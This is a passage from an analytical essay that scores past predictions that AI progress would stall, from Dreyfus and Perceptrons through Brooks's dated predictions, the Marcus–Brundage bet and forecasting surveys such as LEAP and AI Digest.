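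Even careful people can leave the terms of a bet ambiguous. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set his 8% against the 16% given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher. Traders on Manifold later complained that Yudkowsky's original comment and Christiano's post were worded differently, so it was unclear what would count. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage instead left their bet on ten tasks to a panel of judges. Judges can handle unforeseen cases, but the bettors should choose the judges at the start, while both sides still think they will win.

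## What became of earlier predictions that AI would stall

People have been predicting stalls in AI for about sixty years, mostly without resolution criteria. The fairest way to score these predictions is to judge the reason separately from the date. If someone said in 2022 that AI wouldn't do a task before 2030 because it needed a better algorithm, and researchers found that algorithm in 2024, the forecaster was wrong about the date but right about the reason.

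### The slowdowns of the 1970s

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND. He looked at game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition, and found quick success on easy cases followed by diminishing returns. He thought this happened because people sense which features of a situation matter without checking all the others, while a program had to work through explicit facts and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that nobody could write down everyday understanding as explicit facts and rules.

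Dreyfus was largely right about programs built from hand-written rules. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Dreyfus had reported that no program yet played even amateur chess, but readers took him to mean that none ever would, and many people remember him for that claim. Readers treated his 1967 loss to an MIT program called Mac Hack as a refutation. Deep Blue later became the best player in the world by examining about 200 million positions a second, without anything like a grandmaster's sense of the board. So even if Dreyfus was right about how people think, he could still be wrong about what a machine can achieve by other means.

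*Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved limits on what simple perceptrons can compute. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose it should output 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both off the total is 0, so t can't be negative. Each input alone must push the total above t, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so whatever the weights, the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. Minsky and Papert also proved more general limits, for example on telling whether a figure is all in one piece.

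Their proofs don't cover networks with more layers of adjustable weights. One extra layer solves the problem above, using one unit that detects when at least one input is on and another that detects when both are. The output subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew this, but they doubted that larger networks would achieve much, and nobody had a good way to train them. Gary Marcus, in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), called those doubts "in hindsight unduly pessimistic".

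According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, mainstream research on perceptrons ended abruptly in 1969, and funding for neural networks was hard to find until the early 1980s. During this slowdown of about 15 years, Paul Werbos discovered backpropagation, the method later used to train the extra layers, but few people followed it up. The forecast that people drew from the theorems was false, although the theorems themselves are still true. The forecast was partly self-fulfilling for a while because researchers who believed it stopped working on neural networks.

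In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. According to Pathmind's *AI winter*, he argued that the number of possibilities a program has to search can grow so fast that it overwhelms any gain in computing power. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ten moves ahead means considering about 590 trillion sequences, and a computer 1,000 times faster can look only two moves further. This limits exhaustive search, but a program can avoid the problem by learning which moves to ignore, as Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did in 2016.

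British funding mostly stopped for about ten years. The slowdown was shorter elsewhere, and *AI Winter Sets In* describes a recovery by the early 1980s. A second slowdown came in the late 1980s. Personal computers destroyed the market for the expensive machines that ran AI programs, and companies found that large collections of rules broke easily and cost a lot to maintain, much as Dreyfus would have expected.

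### The AI winter of 2018

On 28 May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, published a blog post that got nearly a quarter of a million views. VentureBeat reprinted it as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018). Piekniewski thought interest in AI would almost certainly collapse again at some point, "perhaps sooner rather than later", but said nobody could give a date.

Piekniewski's main technical reason for predicting a stall was that deep learning did not scale. Image classifiers had stopped improving at about 100 times the compute of AlexNet. He expected more compute to achieve little without at least ten times as much data, which in practice only simulated games could supply. He also noted that the prominent researcher Andrew Ng had gone from 0.80 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26, and took this as a sign of fading confidence.

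The scaling argument failed within about two years. The data it said was lacking existed as text on the internet, and in 2020 GPT-3 had nearly 3,000 times as many parameters as AlexNet. Piekniewski was right that scores on one image test had flattened, but by his own account AlexNet had essentially solved that test, so scores had little room to rise.

He did better on self-driving cars, where he expected the hype to falter first. Piekniewski (2018) reviewed his forecast that October in *AI winter* and reported that Tesla had postponed its promised coast-to-coast drive without human help and removed the "full self-driving" option from its order forms.

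Other evidence in the review was soon out of date. He mentioned that AI still hadn't solved the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and three days later he added that OpenAI had done it. He also quoted François Chollet, the creator of a popular deep learning library, who thought progress was the slowest in five years. That same month, Google published BERT, a transformer that set records on a range of language tests.

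Piekniewski also argued that hype lags behind reality, so sold-out conferences didn't count against his forecast. Because it gave no date and discounted good news in advance, the forecast can't strictly be wrong, but the AI winter he predicted hasn't come after eight and a half years.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks shared many of these doubts and put dates on them. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, most of which gave the earliest year he expected something to happen. By January 2023, he counted 14 as exactly right and one as too pessimistic (Brooks, 2023). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he thought the list had held up well but that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he settled every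 remaining prediction dated before 2030, including two about robotics that he settled 18 months early.

| Prediction of January 2018 | His date | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | He counts large language models, in 2023 |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco looks like one, but he doesn't count it |
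| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration not before 2026 | No demonstration |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | In use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No robot reliably does even one |
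| A conversational agent with long-term context | In use in 2025 | He thinks he was too optimistic |

His record on robots is excellent, and better than that of the people he was answering. He collected 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and in his judgement none has come true, even late.

Two of his verdicts are disputable. The language models of 2023 were deep neural networks, so they were hardly beyond deep learning, and that prediction, read literally, is still open until the end of 2027.

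The other is Waymo, which Brooks rejects because staff can advise its cars remotely. The objection has substance. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested help at dark traffic lights that they blocked intersections. Brooks had also stated his rule early, writing in January 2019 that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". But Waymo's staff don't steer. They may tell a car to ignore a dead signal, for instance, and it drives itself. If that counts as driverless, Waymo arrived eight years before he thought possible. When he judged the 50-city prediction, he relaxed his definition to include services like Waymo's, and he still expects to be right.

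Predictions of the form "not before" are easier to get right than they look, because they come true if nothing happens. Brooks compensates by keeping his whole list public and marking the entries where he was too optimistic. His underlying reasoning, that new technology takes far longer to deploy in the physical world than to demonstrate, has held up well.

Brooks has also made a prediction close to claim (a). He expects the cost of training and running today's networks to push researchers to look for replacements for the networks' artificial neurons, organization and learning methods. He predicts that there will be several candidates by 2036 but no clear winner.

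### Marcus and the wall

In his Nautilus essay of 10 March 2022, Marcus wrote that deep learning might already be running into scaling limits and "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", but he gave no date. He had three main reasons. The published scaling laws measured how well models predict words rather than how well they comprehend. Models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. And he thought deep learning needed help from symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and variables of ordinary software.

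Gary Marcus's examples of deep learning's limits were fair. He and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had stirred a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map every time, a symbolic program outscored the best deep learning entry by three to one.

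The essay's forecast about reasoning and common sense soon failed. GPT-4 came out a year and four days after the essay and was much better at both. The complaint about truthfulness has lasted longer. In September 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) began its list of machines' remaining weaknesses with their tendency to make things up.

Marcus's argument about symbols is harder to judge. The mathematical proofs of 2026 depended on Lean, the kind of symbolic software he had in mind, so he can fairly say that neural networks benefit from such help. But he had expected researchers to combine the two in hybrid systems. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the networks learned to write symbolic proofs, which a separate program checks.

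Marcus's later claims are harder to disprove. The headline of a February 2025 commentary on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page is that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI", and in an interview with Communications of the ACM he described the 2022 essay as being about why scaling wouldn't get to AGI. The essay does make that argument, but scaling could bring enormous improvements every year and still not produce AGI, so the claim is consistent with almost any amount of progress. His earlier suggestion that returns might already be diminishing could be tested sooner, and it soon proved wrong for the abilities that matter most here.

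Marcus was right about some optimists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do the job better within five years. Marcus noted in 2022 that AI had not yet replaced any radiologists.

### A bet conceded early

Also in 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against very fast progress. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events and bet at even odds that no more than one would happen before 2026. The events were:

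- a score above 80% on every subject of the MMLU exam
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the contest problems in APPS, a programming test
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run using $1 billion of hardware, or more than 10³⁰ FLOP
- a robot that washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed
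- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

A commenter who mostly agreed with them answered no to six of the seven for both 2026 and 2030, but expected the seventh, a billion-dollar training run, by 2030.

One of those six, Olympiad gold, came in July 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, equivalent to five perfect solutions at seven points each. The bet required it to be clear that the questions weren't in the training data. This is often hard to establish, but it was fairly easy here because the problems were new.

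The commenter gave no reason for doubting Olympiad gold, but wrote that reaching 90% on the easier MATH test would take significant improvements in algorithms. Reasoning models were such an improvement and passed 90% in 2024, so the commenter was wrong only about the date. The commenter, who works with robots, cited hardware limits as the reason for answering no on dishes, and that reasoning still looks sound.

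Barnett and Besiroglu conceded early on their bet, which two people had taken. Barnett decided in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and conceded in March 2023. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, and both paid. Barnett didn't think he had strictly lost yet when he conceded. For instance, GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% in each of its 57 subjects.

Looking back, Barnett was surprised that more people hadn't taken the bet, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen how poor his predictions were. The terms were also unfavorable to him, because if the seven events were independent, a probability of only about 23% for each would give a 50% chance of at least two. An even bet was worthwhile for him and Besiroglu only if they thought nearly every event on the list was quite unlikely.

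### Reports that progress had flattened

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. The reports were broadly accurate about pretraining. Orion became GPT-4.5, which scored below o1 on Epoch AI's index.

Many readers concluded that AI as a whole was slowing down, and Cole Wyeth's doubts about scale date from the following winter. The readers' conclusion lasted about six weeks, until OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December with a large gain on FrontierMath. The method that would replace larger pretraining runs as the main source of progress had been public since September.

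In August 2025, GPT-5 disappointed many of its users, and articles again asked whether AI had stopped improving. There was less reason to think so this time. People were comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was only four months older. GPT-5 was a big advance over GPT-4, and the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at the same rate afterwards. Frequent releases make each step look small, so a disappointing launch is weak evidence about the trend.

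### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage gives a better test of scepticism, because they settled the tasks beforehand. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten:

1. follow a new film and answer questions about it
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
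5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make paradigm-shifting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The judges may count a task that nobody has attempted if it looks feasible with about $1 million of compute and ten weeks of one person's work. This rule covers tasks that no company has a reason to test.

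At those odds, Brundage needs at least a 91% chance of winning to break even. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

Marcus also made a shorter-term prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judged that he was correct and that AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not four of the tasks. On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number solved was still "approximately zero".

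He has a stake in the answer, and by December that count looks too low. The tenth task is the strongest candidate to add. Its judges can use 20 papers that rely only on mathematics already in a computer-checkable library, or within a few pages' reading of one. Nobody seems to have run the test, but systems that can produce 17 million lines of checked proof for the Riemann hypothesis are probably close to passing. The novel may also be within reach, since Metaculus forecasters give it a 99% chance before 2030.

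The legal briefs and biographies require a model never to make things up, and Marcus's prediction that models would keep doing so is the one that has held longest. The coding task is similarly strict. Agents can now finish long software jobs, but the task requires them to write "bug-free" code "reliably".

Brundage can win only if AI fails no more than two of the tasks, and it may fail both the books and the screenplays. It would then have to succeed at every other task, including the Nobel-calibre discovery, and the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much human involvement is too much. Marcus remains the favourite, even though AI has improved much faster than his 2022 writing suggested. His advantage comes from choosing tasks that demand reliability or the highest human standard, because a system can improve enormously without reaching either.

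### No AGI on 1 January 2030

An Effective Altruism Forum post forecasts that AGI will neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. It is too early to score that forecast, but the reasons its author gave in spring 2025 can be checked.

The first was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Most people find them fairly easy. The author listed scores of zero for every model from GPT-2 to o3-mini and nonzero scores, both below 5%, only for o3 and o1-pro, and described the trend as mostly a flat line. A commenter corrected some of the figures, pointing out that o3-mini had scored 1.5%, and said models might jump to high scores within a generation or two. Less than a year later, in February 2026, Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

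| Reason given in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models score almost nothing on ARC-AGI-2 | No longer true |
| Progress is slow and incremental | Wrong, at least in mathematics and programming |
| Models make glaring errors in everyday use | Still partly true; Marcus puts invented answers first |
| AI has had little visible effect on productivity | Still largely true; in September Marcus pointed to disappointing new figures from the San Francisco Fed |
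| Progress on self-driving has been dismal | Weaker; Cruise has closed, but Waymo has grown |
| AGI needs deep discoveries that could take decades | Open |

The ARC-AGI-2 argument failed, but that doesn't refute the forecast. The author had said in the discussion that the benchmark was only meant to detect incremental progress towards an AGI, and that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system was one. By that account, the result shows progress, which the author had thought was missing. The long run of zero scores turned out to be little help in predicting later performance, as with the three-digit sums that GPT-3's smaller versions failed.

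The post's remaining reasons mostly concern useful work outside tests. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a similar gap. Models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and researchers have resorted to unusual experiments to measure this, such as putting AI managers in charge of a real café and shop. The podcast piece treats the nature of that gap as one of the four biggest unresolved questions about AGI forecasts. The post's forecast may therefore turn out right, even though its main evidence held up for less than a year. The second half of the forecast, that AGI won't be "imminent" either, will be hard to judge whatever happens.

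### Which reasons failed and which held

Critics have often been right that a method was near its limit. Single-layer perceptrons, exhaustive search, hand-written rules and ever larger pretraining runs all had roughly the weaknesses that critics described. The forecasts failed where they assumed that researchers would keep using the same method. Neural network research took about 15 years to recover from *Perceptrons*, while reasoning models appeared two months before the reports of November 2024 that pretraining had slowed. This is a problem for claim (c), because if the critics were right about the old methods, later progress must have depended partly on new ones.

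Low scores and months without major advances have been poor evidence that AI would stall. Montezuma's Revenge, ARC-AGI-2 and the launch of GPT-5 each seemed to show a limit, and each time that impression lasted between a few days and a year. Doubts about robots, self-driving cars and reliability have held up for much longer. These doubts concern jobs in which a rare mistake has serious consequences, or in which software has to act in the physical world.

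Selected forecasts can make either side look foolish. AI Forecast Ledger tracks the public predictions it considers the loudest. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of Olympiad gold had come true, and the other four were too optimistic. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the previous 18 months. *2025 in AI predictions* suggests one reason for the difference, which is that people who make striking forecasts about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot to happen soon.

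Lists of famous stagnation forecasts overrepresent failures, because people enjoy quoting the ones that failed. Few remember who correctly said in 2017 that robotaxis would be late. Brooks's list has less of this bias than most, since he fixed its contents in advance and has reported on all of them, including the ones that went badly. The recent failures also aren't independent. Piekniewski cited Marcus with admiration in 2018, and everyone who predicted a stall between then and 2025 doubted the same boom, so their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

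## How forecasting panels and surveys did on AI progress

Since 2016, several groups have asked many people the same questions about AI's future and kept all the answers, which makes for a fairer test than a list of famous predictions. Most respondents underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but they predicted its effect on the wider economy more accurately. Very few of the questions separated gains due to better methods from gains due to more compute.

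### Forecasts of test scores

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest through the forecasting company Hypermind. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political events, forecast the best AI scores on two tests in June 2022. On MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice exam, the best score at the time of the contest was 44%. They predicted 57%, and the best score reached 68%. On MATH, a set of contest problems for strong high-school students, the best model had scored about 7% when the test came out in January 2021. They predicted about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best score was 50%.

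AI researchers would probably have done no better. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, writing about the contest on their blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023, noted that Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was lower than the contestants'. He thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. His forecasts improved with practice. In mid-2022 he forecast scores for July 2023, and the actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither should have surprised him.

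The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

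| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. The four errors probably had much the same cause, so they shouldn't count as four separate failures.

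The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected renewable hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year by a factor of at least 30. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 produced much better results. AI Digest collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the outcomes.

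| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
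| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Based on the written explanations, Epoch AI suspected that some forecasters had ignored the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing a high score in case it attracted scrutiny. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and Epoch AI couldn't fully explain why.

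Part of the accuracy came from good timing. On 20 December, about midway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 25% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that was already above the median earlier forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents raised their forecasts.

The respondents were also unusual in that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this after 2030 forecast the test scores slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily be chance. People can therefore disagree about claim (d), that there will be no human-level AI before 2030, while expecting similar test scores.

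A more conventional group of experts did worse on FrontierMath, even with later information. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy at its public launch in November 2025. They answer new questions about once a month, and superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same ones. Benjamin Todd, who joined in August 2025, forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. Todd reported in October 2026 that the best score had passed 32% a year early and reached 94% by September, about the score he had expected in 2030.

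Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, was also well above average, at 23% for the end of 2026. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Most participants expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated range, and the other two were far too low.

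### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Test scores are a narrow measure, so some surveys ask when AI will be able to do a particular thing. The best known is a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Her team wrote to everyone it could find who had published in certain leading conferences and journals, kept the invitation vague about the topic, and paid people to take part. In 2023 about 15% of those invited responded. The team sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents so that it can ask more questions in total, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

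In the latest survey, from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, 28 years earlier. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the 2023 respondents had expected this in 27 years, or about 2050. The expected date therefore became about four years later during the year that reasoning models appeared, though a difference that small could be chance.

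That 28-year error is real, but a tally of the long-range forecasts that can already be scored will contain too many underestimates of progress. Someone scoring a 2054 forecast in 2026 can tell if the event came early, but can't tell until after 2054 if it came late. If progress on other distant milestones is slow, the forecasting errors won't show up for decades.

Researchers' answers also depend heavily on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates seem inconsistent. AI Impacts advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates. Surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting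 and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If so, researchers in general expected even slower progress than the surveys showed, and their error was larger.

The LEAP experts came closer on mathematics. Their median was a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. This is an easier condition than solving one alone. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

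Cotra, who came third among the 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey, made predictions about more everyday tasks in January 2026. In each of five fields, she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and another that she gave about 20%. She scored them before the year ended, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), and the table shows her verdicts as of 13 August.

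| Field | About 80% likely | Verdict | About 20% likely | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* after 50 hours' practice | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
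| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Probably met | Make a much longer or better game, as good as ones she admires | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal from scratch | Ambiguous |

Cotra at first thought the last prediction had clearly come true, because AI agents had found more than a dozen new proofs and counterexamples. Others replied that the agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. The discoveries of that autumn support her on the mathematics but don't show whether the agents could write the paper.

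She was sure that no AI had yet planned a wedding from start to finish, because companies would have every reason to sell such a service and she thought she would have heard of the first one. She expected poor reliability and judgement to cause trouble in a project that large. In *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game, agents with specially built software won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest setting but none of 21 at a slightly harder one.

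Overall, Cotra felt that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of milestones met is weaker evidence of this on its own. Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of the year, or about three by 13 August if they came at an even rate. By that date, three had been met or probably met, and a fourth was in dispute. Her estimate therefore depends on how close she judged the others to be, and on mathematics, where AI was well ahead of her forecast. She also warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

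### Why so many forecasts were low

In early 2025, Todd wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further.

His other explanation is that he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model starts at 2% and its odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, double every few months. Its score is about 4% after one doubling, 14% after three, 40% after five and 91% after nine. A forecaster who saw the first gain of two points and added two more for each later doubling would predict 20% after nine doublings instead of 91%.

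Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then improved. The AI Digest survey fits his account, since many respondents extrapolated from fast recent progress and their forecasts were good for most of the tests.

The tournament points to a third cause, low estimates of training spending, which matters more for claim (c), that capabilities will rise only through compute and training. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A reader of the full report commented on Cotra and Piper's post that the experts had started much higher but lowered their forecasts after discussion. The prediction proved wrong more than three years before 2030. In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a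 year. It marked the prediction as a miss in 2024, but spending has since passed that level.

The tournament's participants therefore underestimated scale. Someone who believed that only compute mattered but forecast spending correctly could have expected rapid progress on every test in the tournament. The participants' mistakes are evidence that progress was fast, but they are little evidence of whether better methods caused it.

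Over the 38 questions, individual participants didn't beat a rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

### Predictions that expected too much

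Jessica Taylor found the opposite pattern in *2025 in AI predictions*. She judged that nine of the twelve predictions about 2025 in her collection overestimated AI. Elon Musk had thought that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another forecaster thought it would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. One of the exceptions was Taylor's own prediction that models would still fail at a kind of word puzzle. She wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

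Taylor's result doesn't contradict the surveys, because she collected predictions that people had chosen to make in public. Suppose 1,000 people have a view on when AI will pass some test, and their median of three years turns out to be right. Only the 100 who expect it within a year post about it, because the others don't think a later date is worth posting. After a year, every collected prediction has proved too early, although the whole group's median was right. Taylor pointed out this selection effect herself and called her list a convenience sample.

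Some of these predictions missed by only a little. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, and the best score came within a point of that the following November. Another gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's early reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and a later OpenAI model solved one about eight months after the deadline. Todd similarly observed that when the heads of AI companies said something would happen in six months, assuming it would take 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

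The State of AI Report's record is more systematic, because it publishes about ten predictions a year and grades all of them. Of the 69 it had graded by 2026, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. Its predictions were weakest on timing. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but chips did not become central to export controls until 2022. With half credit for partly correct predictions, it scored 75% on what companies would build and how people would use those products, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics.

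This record, which the writers grade themselves, suggests that they expected developments slightly too early. It can't show whether they were overconfident, because they gave no probabilities. A 48% success rate would be excellent for predictions they thought had a one-in-five chance, but poor for ones they thought nearly certain.

The 2016 survey is the best evidence that researchers can get the speed of AI progress roughly right. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared its forecasts for 32 milestones with outcomes by 2023 and judged them "just right" overall. But Cotra and Piper noticed that errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out. Game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly than researchers expected, while language and programming had advanced faster. The researchers who answered in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, did worse. They thought AI was years away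 from writing a high-school history essay, but it could do so within months.

Even the most aggressive forecasts may no longer be too fast. Todd reported that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, this speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They called it "very unexpected", though several of them had worked on the scenario.

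### Revenue, jobs and the economy

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the true figure of about $6.4 billion, but Epoch AI showed that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the true starting figure, while actual revenue grew 4.8 times.

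The LEAP superforecasters made a similar mistake about 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading companies may be too high, although the outcome could still fall within his range.

The cautious forecasts have held up much better on AI's wider effects. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Most LEAP participants expected people to use AI in 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, which is still small. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030.

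AI revenue can be high while the economy barely changes. Revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion is about 0.3% of US output, so a forecaster could be wrong about revenue by a factor of two and still be right about GDP. Companies also pay for AI before they have reorganized their work to benefit from it.

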